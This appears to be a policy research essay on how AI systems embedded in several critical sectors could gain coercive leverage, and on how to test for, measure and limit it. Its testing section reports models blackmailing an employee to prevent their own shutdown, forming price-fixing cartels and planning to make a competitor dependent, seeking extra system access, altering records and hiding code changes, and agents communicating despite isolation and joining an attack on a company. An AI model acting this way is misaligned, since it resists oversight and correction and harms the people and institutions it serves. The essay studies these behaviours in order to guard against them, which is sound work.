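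In Mohseni's terms, an off switch is one way for people to impose a loss on an AI if bargaining fails. But if the AI runs several essential services, shutting it down would also impose a loss on people. The model assumes that each side suffers its full loss when talks break down, and doesn't address whether people would go through with a shutdown. A government that expects to lose 60 per cent of what it had before AI may hesitate, and an AI that expects it to hesitate has less reason to make concessions. Backup staff would therefore reduce what people lose and make their threat of a shutdown easier to believe.

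## Testing whether AI systems build and use leverage

Experiments can partly answer whether a real AI system would behave like the one in Mohseni's model. Suppose an agent clears payments for a country's banks. It finds leverage if it works out that the banks no longer employ anyone who could take over. It uses leverage if it slows payments until somebody gives it more computing power. It builds leverage if, without being instructed to, it persuades the banks to dismiss the last employees who could do its job. These behaviours need different tests, because an agent may understand its leverage and never use it, and an experiment that gives the agent leverage from the start can't show whether it would have built any itself.

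### Blackmail in fictional firms

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers by giving them jobs in fictional companies and then obstructing their goals. In one scenario, a model could prevent its own shutdown by blackmailing an employee. Models from every developer sometimes chose harmful actions of this kind. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a short summary of later research, reports that the highest rate of blackmail was 96 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.

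Blackmail is a simple form of linkage because it threatens harm in one area (a person's reputation) to win a concession in another (the decision to switch the model off). But the researchers supplied the secret and deliberately blocked every ethical way to reach the goal. When an ethical way was available, the models generally preferred it. The tests therefore show that models would use leverage when nothing else worked, but not how often they would seek it out. Anthropic knew of no real case of this behavior at the time.

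Training has since changed this behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked largely with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved 22 per cent of the time across three fictional dilemmas that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. The most efficient training data consisted of conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical problem and the AI gave careful advice. A small set of these cut the rate to about zero.

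Training on near-copies of a test can make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training lowered the model's score without improving its behaviour in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. When Anthropic tried a wider range of simulated deployments, it found other failures, such as agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

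Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is good evidence about blackmail in a fictional firm, but weaker evidence about whether an agent would make a bank's contract depend on a rule for the power grid, because the agent might see that as ordinary negotiation.

### Threats between simulated states

In other experiments, models play governments that can hurt each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

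The models threatened readily and rarely gave way. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model in any game chose any of the eight available concessions, some of which were minor. In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal but lost all four games it played against other models, because its opponents learned that it would hold back. When the scenario had a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight games. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Still, a tester who saw only the games without a deadline would have thought GPT-5.2 was very restrained.

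The wording of a prompt also affects how much models escalate. For *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), Adl and Williams ran 3,604 games about American pressure on Denmark to give up Greenland, with eight models in six roles. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. When prompts stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, escalation fell almost to its original rate. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 per cent of games.

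Both experiments cast the models as national leaders and gave them leverage at the start, so the results are better evidence of how models handle threats in a role that calls for them than of what a payments agent would do. The results also suggest a problem with using models to play the officials in a test of coercion. If models hardly ever concede, threats may appear to achieve nothing in the test even if human officials would give in.

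### Bargaining over several issues

Linking issues takes some skill, and earlier models negotiated poorly. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites 2024 research in which models bargaining over several issues often accepted offers clearly worse than an available alternative. Newer models nearly always reach a deal but may take too long. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), they agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, but after losses from delay they kept only 66.2 per cent of the possible gains, compared with 96.4 per cent for ideally rational bargainers. A model that wins few concessions in a test may therefore be unable to use its leverage rather than unwilling, and later models may win more.

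The published design closest to a test of linkage is probably *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), a game in which agents for six countries bargained over tariffs and shares of trade in several products. The simulation then carried out the signed deals, within limits such as each exporter's production capacity, and scored each country's economy. Agents with a standard prompt reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but scored only 57.1 out of 100 on the economic index. Agents that learned from the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. This is a good reason to score concessions by their later effects rather than by the number of deals signed.

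An agent in TradeWar could offer access to cobalt in return for better terms on machinery. But each country has one agent for all its products, so the game can't show whether that agent wins more than several separate agents would.

### Making a competitor dependent

The best evidence that models build leverage without being told to comes from simulated vending businesses. In Vending-Bench, a test by the start-up Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending business for a simulated year. In the Arena version, several models run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another.

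According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It had not been told to make competitors dependent on it, but it wrote of "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. The Japanese site TechFeed reports that in July 2026, Claude Opus 5 started wholesaling on its own initiative and offered its rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices.

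That offer is issue linkage because it tied the price of supplies to a concession on retail prices. A discount isn't a threat while the rival has other suppliers, but it becomes more like one once the rival relies on the cheap stock, because dependence shifts the baseline, as it did for the banks that had let their staff go.

Models could win without these tactics. Opus 5 finished its round with about $7,000, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400. In an earlier round GPT-5.5 won simply by charging less, and Andon Labs' chief executive called its conduct "basically clean", according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. The behaviour has not declined steadily from one model to the next. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and had apparently stopped using their deceptive and power-seeking tactics.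 Less than two weeks later, Fable 5 used them again.

Vending-Bench instructs models to make as much money as possible, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that a simulation doesn't prove a model would behave the same way in a live business. Even so, the models identified dependence as useful without being told that it was, and at least some of them acted on this.

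### Seeking power on a computer

Power-seeking is much less common when a model's task is routine. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models maintain a simulated computer system through 2,800 tasks. Each task had a harmless solution but also let the model take more than it needed. For example, a model asked to set up secure logins could add a key that gave it permanent access. After correction against human ratings, power-seeking rates ranged from zero to about 5 per cent across the models. The AI graders caught power-seeking every time when models were openly prompted to do it, so lax grading doesn't seem to explain the low rates.

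Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, got a similar figure from a different set of tasks. In 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 per cent), a model broke its instructions to do something useful for many goals, such as preserving itself. The researchers varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring the model and whether it could reach the goal honestly.

Neither test would detect the kind of leverage that matters most for an integrated AI system, which comes from people depending on its work. SysAdmin counts an action as power-seeking only if it goes beyond what the task requires. An agent that did only its assigned work in banks, the power grid and hospitals would therefore get a perfect score, even if it gained a great deal of leverage because nobody else knew how to do that work anymore.

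### Separate agents acting together

The tests described so far mostly examine single agents or competing agents. Copies of a model in different sectors could exert joint leverage only if they acted together, and an incident in July 2026 shows that separate agents can do this. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated during a test that was supposed to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

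Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others. This behavior resembles slack sharing, in which a supplier accepts less in one sector to gain more in another. It also fits the legal test that treats copies as one party if a gain for one counts as a gain for the rest.

However, the agents had similar tasks and a shared interest in how the test was scored. A copy that clears payments and one that runs dispatch may have no such shared interest. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, and those that did were attacking a target, not demanding a concession from it. The incident makes it unsafe to assume that agents are separate just because they were meant to be, but it doesn't show that they would bargain together.

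### What a test can miss

Models may recognise that they are in a test, and this can bias the result. A model might behave better because it expects somebody to read its answers, or worse because it takes the situation for fiction. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude Sonnet 4 read the dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. It misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

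Azarm and colleagues made their simulated computer realistic and searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they suspected a test. This search misses any suspicion a model doesn't write down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose realistic tasks with low stakes, which are less likely to make a model suspicious or lead it to play a role. But a small breach in a low-stakes task is weak evidence of what the same model would do with a country's payments.

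Tests can also miss rare behaviour. Divided evenly, the SysAdmin tasks come to 400 for each model. If a model seeks power once in every 1,000 tasks, there is about a 67 per cent chance that it won't do so in any of the 400. At that rate, a system that performs a million tasks a day would seek power about a thousand times a day.

Repeating the same scene wouldn't reveal leverage that comes from combining deployments. In the country with one emergency team, separate tests of a payments agent and a dispatch agent would each show little leverage, but not how much an agent running both services would have. Experiments with several agents are still small. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that studies of collusion between AI agents often use only two agents and a fixed way of interacting.

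### A proposed test for linkage

No published experiment seems to compare one agent that serves several sectors with separate agents that serve the same sectors. The design below is a proposal, and all its numbers are invented.

A simulated country uses AI for payments, grid dispatch and hospital supplies. Each sector has a safety rule that slows the AI's work. In one version of the simulation, a single agent runs all three services. In the other, each service has its own agent, which sees only that sector's records and deals with the government only about that sector. Every agent has the same goal of getting as much work done as possible across all three services. The instructions contain no reference to threats or the safety rules.

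The government knows what each rule is worth to it and what it would lose if a service stopped.

| | Payments | Dispatch | Hospital supplies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of dropping the rule | 2 | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| Loss if the service stops | 14 | 4 | 3 | 21 |

If the government believes every threat, an agent that controls only payments can get the payments rule dropped, because the government would lose 2 points by dropping it and 14 if the threat were carried out. The other two agents can't get their rules dropped. A single agent that threatens all three services can get every rule dropped, because the government would lose 20 points by conceding and 21 by refusing. The losses from the three services add up in this version, so the single agent wins 18 more points of concessions only because the excess from the payments threat makes up for the shortfall in the other two. A later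 version could add an emergency team that can replace only one service at a time.

Agents may also win concessions by persuasion or by fair trades, which a measure of coercion has to leave out. The experimenters would therefore repeat each version with agents that can't slow or stop their services. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) has a useful way to keep score: it gives each party in a five-issue negotiation a points value for every possible outcome. Here the score is the cost to the government of the rules it drops. Over 100 runs, the average scores might be:

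| | Agents can't interrupt service | Agents can interrupt service |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate agents** | 3 | 5 |
| **One agent** | 4 | 13 |

The power to interrupt service adds 2 points for the separate agents and 9 for the single agent. The 7-point difference is the estimated effect of linkage. The single agent's extra point in the left-hand column might come from knowing more, or from offering trades across sectors that suit both sides, but it isn't coercion.

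The model of Clayton and colleagues provides a check. If three officials are each responsible for only one sector, slack in payments can't help win a concession on dispatch, so the 7 points should almost disappear. If the points don't, the test is measuring something other than shared slack.

Either people or a program should play the government, and the program should concede whenever its expected loss exceeds the cost of the rule. A model is less suitable for this role because Payne's games suggest it might never concede. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) warns that results can change with the model and the software around it, so the experimenters should repeat the comparison with several models and with different wording and deadlines.

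An agent might also apply pressure silently, by letting payments slow down after the government refuses a request about the grid. A method from research on cartels can detect this. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that high prices alone don't prove collusion between AI agents. Researchers also need to know how an agent would respond if its rival cut prices, even if the rival never does. To test for linkage, experimenters could save the simulation just before the government answers, then run it forward many times with a refusal and many times with an agreement.

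Suppose the single agent stops all three services in 40 of 100 runs after the government refuses, and in 10 of 100 after it agrees. Agreeing then reduces the government's chance of losing 21 points by 30 percentage points, which is worth 6.3 points. A government that knew this would give up the hospital rule, worth 6 points, but not the dispatch rule, worth 12.

The same simulation could show who can use the leverage. If the company instructs the agent to threaten the government, researchers can measure how often the agent refuses. An agent that never threatens anyone on its own initiative but always obeys such an instruction poses little risk by itself, but it lets the company use all of the agent's leverage.

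To test whether an agent gathers leverage, the experimenters could give the country a backup team and have the agent advise each month on whether to keep paying for it. After a simulated year, they would stop all three services and measure the loss. An agent might recommend cutting the team only to save money, so a comparison group of agents would advise on the same decision without running any of the services. If the loss rises from 21 to 35 when the adviser runs the services, and from 21 to 30 when it doesn't, about 5 points of the increase come from the agent's role in running them.

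Such a test has the same weakness as the others if models can tell that the country isn't real. It also contains only the connections between sectors that its designers know about. If real banks and power companies rely on the same backup supplier and nobody has noticed, the simulation will understate what a single agent could demand.

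## Measuring and monitoring dependence across sectors

To discover before an outage that essential services share a backup supplier, a government would need to know which services use AI, who supplies it, and what would happen if it stopped working. Governments know only part of this so far.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky's *Load-Bearing* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes AI as becoming essential to running the US energy grid, transport and communications. They compare this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, which has exposed them to cyber threats they have struggled with ever since. Pendleton and his colleagues expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer chances for people to step in when something goes wrong, and they want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too expensive. AI in turn depends on electricity,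 water and telecommunications. That may restrain a supplier a little, since a company that stopped grid dispatch in a country where it has data centres could black out its own servers.

Knowing that a sector uses AI doesn't tell us how much the sector would lose without it. According to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*, infrastructure operators use AI for everything from helping staff read control-system data on dashboards to managing electricity load in real time. Staff who lose a dashboard can probably go back to reading the instruments, but losing load management could leave them unable to run the grid. A survey that only counted AI users would treat the two cases the same. Private companies own or operate about 80 per cent of American critical infrastructure, so the government would have to ask them for better data.

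Information about the suppliers is no better. The Financial Stability Board (2025), which watches for risks to the world's financial system, found in a report on monitoring AI in finance that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models. There seem to be no official figures for each company's share of AI use in critical sectors. Investors publish estimates, but these tend to cover businesses in general, and an investor may own part of a company it ranks. Oezcan (2025), in a presentation of the board's work, lists surveys and reports from supervised firms among the ways financial authorities collect data. The difficulties include inconsistent definitions, too little detail, and deciding which uses are critical.

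### What the usual measures miss

Market share is the easiest measure to collect, but leverage doesn't rise in proportion to it. In a summary for general readers, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues measure a powerful state's power over a country by what the country's firms would lose without the inputs that the state and its allies control. They find that a fall in share from 95 to 85 per cent can remove as much power as a fall from 85 to 50.

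A standard formula from economics shows why. If suppliers with a combined share *s* of a market withdraw, the cost of the service to buyers is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−1/(σ − 1)),

where σ is greater than 1 and measures how easily one supplier's product replaces another's. With σ at 5, costs rise by 111 per cent if the missing suppliers had 95 per cent of the market, by 61 per cent if they had 85 per cent, and by 19 per cent if they had half. Losing the first 10 points of market share therefore takes about 50 points off the damage they can do, and losing the next 35 takes off only 42. The size of the alternative explains this. It triples when it grows from 5 to 15 per cent of the market, and it has to reach 45 per cent to triple again.

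Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the share of its imported financial services that came from the United States and its allies fell from 94 to 84 per cent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that this roughly halved the coalition's financial power over Russia, and they think it helped to weaken the sanctions that followed.

If AI services work in the same way, a country could gain a lot of protection by moving a small share of its work to a second supplier. Banks that sent 15 per cent of their work to another AI supplier would already have a contract, working connections and staff who knew the system. But the formula assumes that the alternative supplier can grow to meet demand, and it may be unable to if it is short of chips or relies on the same cloud company as the first. Clayton and colleagues also warn that governments can overdo such precautions, because each government ignores what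 other countries lose when it pulls away from a shared system.

Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, built an index of dependence between countries. For each sector, it takes the share of one country's imports that comes from the other, subtracts the reverse share, and gives the result less weight if buyers can easily switch to substitutes. It then averages the results across sectors. On this measure, Taiwan has power over many countries because it dominates semiconductors, not because its economy is large.

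Liu and Yang compared the index with 19 million diplomatic events between 2001 and 2021, from offers to meet to military threats. When one country's power over another rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the data, engagement and negotiation between them increased by an average of 38.4 per cent the following year. Most of the events weren't directly about trade, which fits the idea that dependence in trade gives countries influence over other matters. But more negotiation doesn't mean more concessions, and Liu and Yang say they can't assess how the talks turned out.

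The index is unsuited to measuring a joint threat. Suppose country A gets 60 per cent of its AI for both payments and dispatch from country B, which gets 10 per cent of each from A. If the measure of substitution is 2 for payments and 5 for dispatch, the sectors score 0.5/2 = 0.25 and 0.5/5 = 0.10, and the index is their average, 0.175. It stays at 0.175 whether A has an emergency team for each service or one team for both. An average suits Liu and Yang's model, in which the coercing country ends up threatening only one sector, determined partly by chance, but it does not suit a supplier that can stop both services at once.

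The index also describes states. For a company, one could subtract the share of its revenue that comes from the target country, but it's not obvious what to subtract for an AI system acting on its own behalf.

The time and cost of switching come closest to measuring vulnerability, but estimates made one customer at a time can badly understate them. If a backup supplier can connect five new customers a week, any single bank can truthfully report that it could switch within a week. But if 60 banks and power companies lose their main supplier on the same day, the last of them will wait 12 weeks.

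### A procedure in five steps

A government could correct for these gaps by working out what each party can stop and what the country would lose if that party stopped all of it. The procedure here is a proposal with invented numbers.

The government begins by listing the functions that rely on AI. It may be able to start from an existing list. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on keeping essential services running, points to a list of 55 critical functions drawn up by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). For each function, the government records the company behind the model, the cloud it runs on, the fallback, and anything the fallback needs. In this example, both AI companies answer to the same foreign government.

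| Service | AI company | Cloud | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A | X | Emergency engineers |
| Grid dispatch | A | Y | The same emergency engineers |
| Hospital orders | B | X | Clerks, who need to pay suppliers electronically |

The second step is to estimate the loss from each outage alone, over a fixed period. For example, in the first month the country might lose 3 million without AI for payments, 3 million without it for dispatch, and 2 million without it for hospital orders. Repeating the estimate for the first day and the first year would separate sensitivity from vulnerability.

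The next step is to test joint outages. A country with 55 functions has 1,485 pairs and about 36 quadrillion combinations in all, so it can't test every one. It can limit the tests to combinations that a single company, cloud or government could bring about, which it can identify from the list. The fourth step is to compare the loss from each joint outage with the sum of the losses from the same outages happening separately.

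| Who could stop the services | Services lost | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company B | Hospital orders | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud Y | Dispatch | 3 | 3 |
| Cloud X | Payments, hospital orders | 5 | 5 |
| Company A | Payments, dispatch | 6 | 20 |
| The companies' government | All three | 8 | 32 |

Company A and cloud X each reach two of the three services, so a count of services would rank them equally. But company A can do four times as much damage because one team of engineers has to cover both payments and dispatch, as in the earlier example.

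If all three services fail, the engineers go to the grid, where a failure would do the most harm. The clerks then can't pay the hospitals' suppliers, and the hospitals' loss rises from 2 million to 12 million. Testing every pair of services would have missed this increase, because the loss stays at 2 million when hospital orders fail with only one other service. If that service is payments, the engineers are free to keep payments running, and if it is grid dispatch, payments never stop.

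The comparison also shows which precautions are worth paying for. A second team of engineers would cut the joint loss that the companies' government could cause from 32 million to 8 million, and would also protect against company A. An agreement that lets hospitals buy on credit in an emergency would cut the loss the government could cause to 22 million, but would not protect against company A. These figures are upper limits on leverage, since a party that could cause a loss may have no credible way to threaten it.

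The last step is an exit drill, in which operators run a service without the AI for a planned period. Chin and colleagues break control into a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which is a useful checklist for the drill. Engineers may still have the switches to run the grid by hand, but no readings if only the AI combines the sensor data. Or they may have both and no longer know what to do. If a plan assumes that the team can take over in four hours and it takes two days in the drill, the government has to redo the earlier estimates.

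Only a joint drill for payments and dispatch would show what happens when both need the same engineers. It would also be riskier than separate drills, so operators would probably start with a simulation and then run the drill on a quiet night, although that would understate the loss on a working day. Kolasky, in *From Code to Concrete*, already calls for mapping and stress-testing the systems that AI runs on, so that one failure doesn't spread. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, told financial firms and their technology providers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). Bailey was talking about cyberattacks, but the preparations for a deliberate cut-off would be much the same.

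### Detecting pressure

A list of dependencies shows who could apply pressure but not whether anyone is doing so, and a successful threat may leave no public trace.

People who know about a threat sometimes mention it while discussing other business. In *Geoeconomic Pressure*, Clayton and colleagues searched for such mentions in analysts' reports and earnings calls, where a company's managers answer questions from investors. They had more than 364,000 transcripts from around the world, about 220,000 documents from companies listed in mainland China and about 200,000 analysts' reports. A language model went through all of them and flagged those that discussed measures such as tariffs, sanctions or export controls. It then answered about 55 questions on each flagged document, including who was applying the pressure, to whom, through which firms and products, and whether the measure was in force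 or only threatened.

The method can detect issue linkage. One episode it found was an American threat in early 2025 to put tariffs on Colombia unless it accepted military planes carrying deported migrants. A version for AI services would need to record what the supplier wanted and in which sector, so that analysts could identify cases where the demand and the threat concerned different issues.

The results look reasonable as far as anyone can check them. Mentions of each measure rise sharply around well-known disputes, and the pattern is similar in earnings calls and analysts' reports. Results varied more between models than they did when the researchers reworded one model's instructions, but Clayton and colleagues put the overall noise in the range of well-regarded surveys. The gaps in the documents are more worrying. Executives may not want to talk about pressure from their own government,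 events in small countries get little attention, and far fewer Russian companies appear after 2022.

These gaps would be wider for AI in critical sectors, because a state-owned grid operator or a public hospital has no investors to brief. A government could instead require essential services to report any supplier demand unrelated to the service being sold. It could have a model read those reports together with incident logs and contract correspondence. Clayton and colleagues ran models with public weights on their own computers so that others could reproduce the work. A government would have another reason to run the model on its own computers, because sending the files to a suspected supplier's model could reveal what the government knew.

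Nobody would report a demand that a supplier never put into words, so a monitor would also have to look at the timing of disruptions. Suppose the payments service normally runs slowly on one day in twenty, but runs slowly on three of the seven days after the energy regulator refuses a request from the same supplier. If each day were independent, the chance of at least three slow days in a week would be about 0.4 per cent. In practice, one fault can slow a service for several days, so the real chance is higher. The pattern would justify asking for an explanation but not accusing anyone. To notice it, the same person would need to see both the banks' logs and the energy regulator's letters.

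### What regulators can see

Financial regulators have gone furthest in supervising technology suppliers directly. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets EU authorities examine the governance, risk management and resilience of suppliers that matter to the whole financial sector. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reports that the authorities started their selection from the registers financial firms keep of their technology contracts. In November 2025 they designated 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. There were still 19 in mid-2026, according to Katten's *HM Treasury designates four critical third parties to the UK financial system*.

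Britain has a similar regime. Its first four designations, which covered subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reported that the Treasury added five more companies on 17 November. None of the nine is a specialist AI developer, although Google and Microsoft also make AI models. A bank that used Anthropic's models through Amazon's cloud would rely on a designated company for the servers but not for the model.

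Thomas's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* explains that British regulators can require designated suppliers to test their resilience, report incidents and hand over information. A monitoring procedure needs these powers, but the regulators can use them only on particular services supplied to the financial sector. If company A from the example were on the British list, the regulators could examine its payments service and would put the loss from an outage at 3 million. Their remit would not cover the grid's dependence on the company, or the 20 million loss it could threaten by stopping both services.

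International work on finance also crosses borders without extending to other sectors, such as electricity. In January 2026, British and European regulators agreed to coordinate their supervision of critical suppliers, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU on Critical Third-Party Tech* (2026). In October, the Financial Stability Board published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that adopt AI. *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption* (Lai, 2026) describes them as a way to gain AI's benefits while managing its risks.

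The United States has come closer to looking across sectors, though mainly in proposals. It has traditionally given each critical sector its own lead agency. A 2023 executive order on AI kept this pattern by telling these agencies to assess the risks of AI in their own sectors, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. An emergency team shared by several sectors could pass every one of these assessments, because each agency looks only at the sectors it is responsible for.

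In August 2026, the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to declare AI critical infrastructure and put CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, reports the group's argument that AI relies on a handful of models and is connected to so many sectors that one attack could spread across several at once. The group chose CISA partly because the agency already oversees eight of the 16 existing sectors and has experience with cross-sector problems. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expected frontier models to be designated eventually, either as a new sector or within an existing one, but predicted that agencies would fight over which of them would lead.

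Of these schemes, only the American proposal would give one body the job of looking at AI across sectors. But Johnson describes it as a way to protect AI companies from attack, and designation would bring them free help such as threat intelligence and incident response. That would do little for a customer whose supplier, or whose supplier's government, deliberately cut off a service. European regulators face a similar problem because they can inspect an American company's local subsidiary but can't overrule a US export ban.

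It also matters who collects the data, because a list of the outages that would hurt a country most would help someone plan a threat. Countries that depend on American AI have good reason to compile their own lists and keep them from the supplier and its government. The EU's contract registers are a possible model. If energy companies and hospitals had to keep registers in the same format, one office could compare them with the banks' registers and find most of the shared suppliers, though it would still have to ask separately about shared engineers.

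## Structural separation and its costs

If such registers showed that one company ran AI for both the banks and the grid, a government could make it give up one of those roles. This is structural separation, a rule that different lines of activity must be run by different companies or on different systems. Governments have mostly used it to stop firms from favouring their own products over rivals', so the case for using it against issue linkage is inferred from that experience.

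Separation by ownership would bar the banks' supplier from also supplying the grid. Neither supplier could then threaten both services unless they agreed to act together, and neither would normally see the other's records.

Separation by model would let one company serve both sectors if it used a different model in each. This would guard against a misbehaving model but not against the company, which could still withdraw both models and compare their logs.

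Under separation by deployment, both sectors use the same model, but each copy has its own memory, data and permissions (the actions it can take, such as halting a payment). An agent that works only for the grid operator can't stop payments to get its way on dispatch, though the company still can.

Separation by contract would forbid the company to suspend one service because of a dispute over the other. The company would still have the technical ability to stop both, so the protection depends on how well a court enforces the contract.

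| Separation by | Can anyone still pool threats? | Can information still cross sectors? |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership** | One company can't. Two companies could by agreement, and a state could by ordering both. | Only if the companies share it, or if a common cloud provider or a state collects it. |
| **Model** | The company can. Two AI systems would have to collude. | Yes, through the company. |
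| **Deployment** | The company can. A single agent can't. | Very little, if the company can't read the data either. |
| **Contract** | The company can, but only by breaking the contract. | Yes, unless the contract also forbids it. |

### Railways, banks and gas pipelines

By 1900, a few American railways had captured the market for anthracite, a hard coal, and they wouldn't give independent mines enough wagons. *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) recounts that Congress responded with the Hepburn Act of 1906, which banned railways from carrying goods that they had produced or owned. Oil and gas interests got pipelines left out of the ban, and several senators won an exemption for timber.

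The railways looked for ways around the separation rule. In 1909, the Supreme Court let them carry coal from a genuinely separate company even if they held shares in it. One railway moved its coal business into a new company that shared the railway's office building and some of its directors, and the railway's vice-president became the new company's president. The Court ruled in 1915 that the two were not trading at arm's length, and by the 1920s the legal test was who controlled a company rather than who held its shares. Railways still dominated coal, partly because J.P. Morgan and other large banks had interests in both industries. An AI company that had to leave the grid could also set up a new firm under its old managers, so a separation rule would have to be based on who controls a firm.

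The separation of banking from commerce is closer to the problem of linkage. Khan imagines a bank that owns a copper business and lends on good terms only to firms that treat that business well. The bank would use its control of credit to win concessions in the copper trade. American law tries to remove this opportunity in advance. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 barred groups with two or more banks from owning most other kinds of business. By 1970, the six largest banks had formed holding companies with only one bank each, which the Act did not cover, and Congress extended the ban to these companies.

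Banking is the only one of Khan's five cases in which the separation has survived, although the Federal Reserve weakened it around 2000 and large banks began trading raw materials. Walmart applied for a kind of banking licence in 2005 but withdrew because of opposition from business groups, unions and members of Congress. This shows that such a rule can last, but not how many threats it has prevented, because a bank with no copper business has no reason to make them.

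The European gas market is a test of what structural separation leaves unchanged. A company that sells gas and also owns the pipeline can keep its rivals' gas out. The European Parliament's *Internal market in natural gas. Third energy package* (2014) lists the three remedies that a 2009 law allowed. The seller could give up the pipelines, keep them but have an independent body operate them, or run them through a subsidiary with safeguards for its independence. Regulators must also approve pipeline operators, and the Energy Community, which extends EU energy rules to neighbouring countries, includes foreign ownership in its checks.

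The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2021) concluded that the stricter separation had helped competition and that gas markets were generally less concentrated than in 2009, though the Commission was judging its own policy. Ressel (2020), a master's thesis, found that none of the EU measures it tested had a significant effect on gas prices, which mainly followed the previous year's oil price. Both findings could be right, since many long-term contracts tied gas prices to oil. Russia challenged the rules at the World Trade Organization, but a panel rejected most of its complaints and backed the separation requirement, according to Natural Gas World's *WTO Upholds EU on Third Energy Package*.

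Separating pipelines from sales did not remove the gas producer's leverage. In a case it closed in 2018, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Gazprom, Russia's state-owned gas company, had offered Bulgaria's state-owned energy company a new supply contract and lower prices only if it joined South Stream, a pipeline project Gazprom was promoting. Such a condition amounts to issue linkage. The Bulgarian company had no other source of gas and its contracts were about to expire, so it agreed despite its financial difficulties. The lower prices made the proposal look partly like an offer, but refusing it could have left the company without gas.

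The Commission accepted commitments from Gazprom without ruling that it had broken the law. Gazprom promised to let the Bulgarian side leave South Stream without paying damages or returning its discounts. EUbusiness reports a broader obligation not to act on any infrastructure advantages that Gazprom had gained through its position in gas supply. The commitments lasted eight years, and Gazprom faced fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them, according to Slaughter and May's *European Commission ends long-running investigation by accepting Gazprom commitments* (2018). But the Commission had opened its investigation in 2012 (Carnegie Endowment, 2015), and Russia had abandoned South Stream long before the case ended.

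Europe had separated its gas pipelines from gas sellers, but it still needed stored gas. In April 2022, Gazprom stopped supplying Bulgaria after it refused a Russian demand to pay in roubles. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/1032* (2022) acknowledged that existing rules were not suited to deliberate disruptions. It required most member states with gas storage to fill it to 80 per cent that year and 90 per cent in later years, and national authorities to refuse approval to storage operators whose controllers might endanger supply.

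### Where separation fails

Suppose a government splits payments and dispatch between two local firms that both rent their model from the same developer. In the country with one emergency team, each local firm can threaten a loss of 3 million, but the developer can still threaten a loss of 20 million by withdrawing the model. Separating ownership works only if it covers every layer where someone could stop both services, including the model and the cloud.

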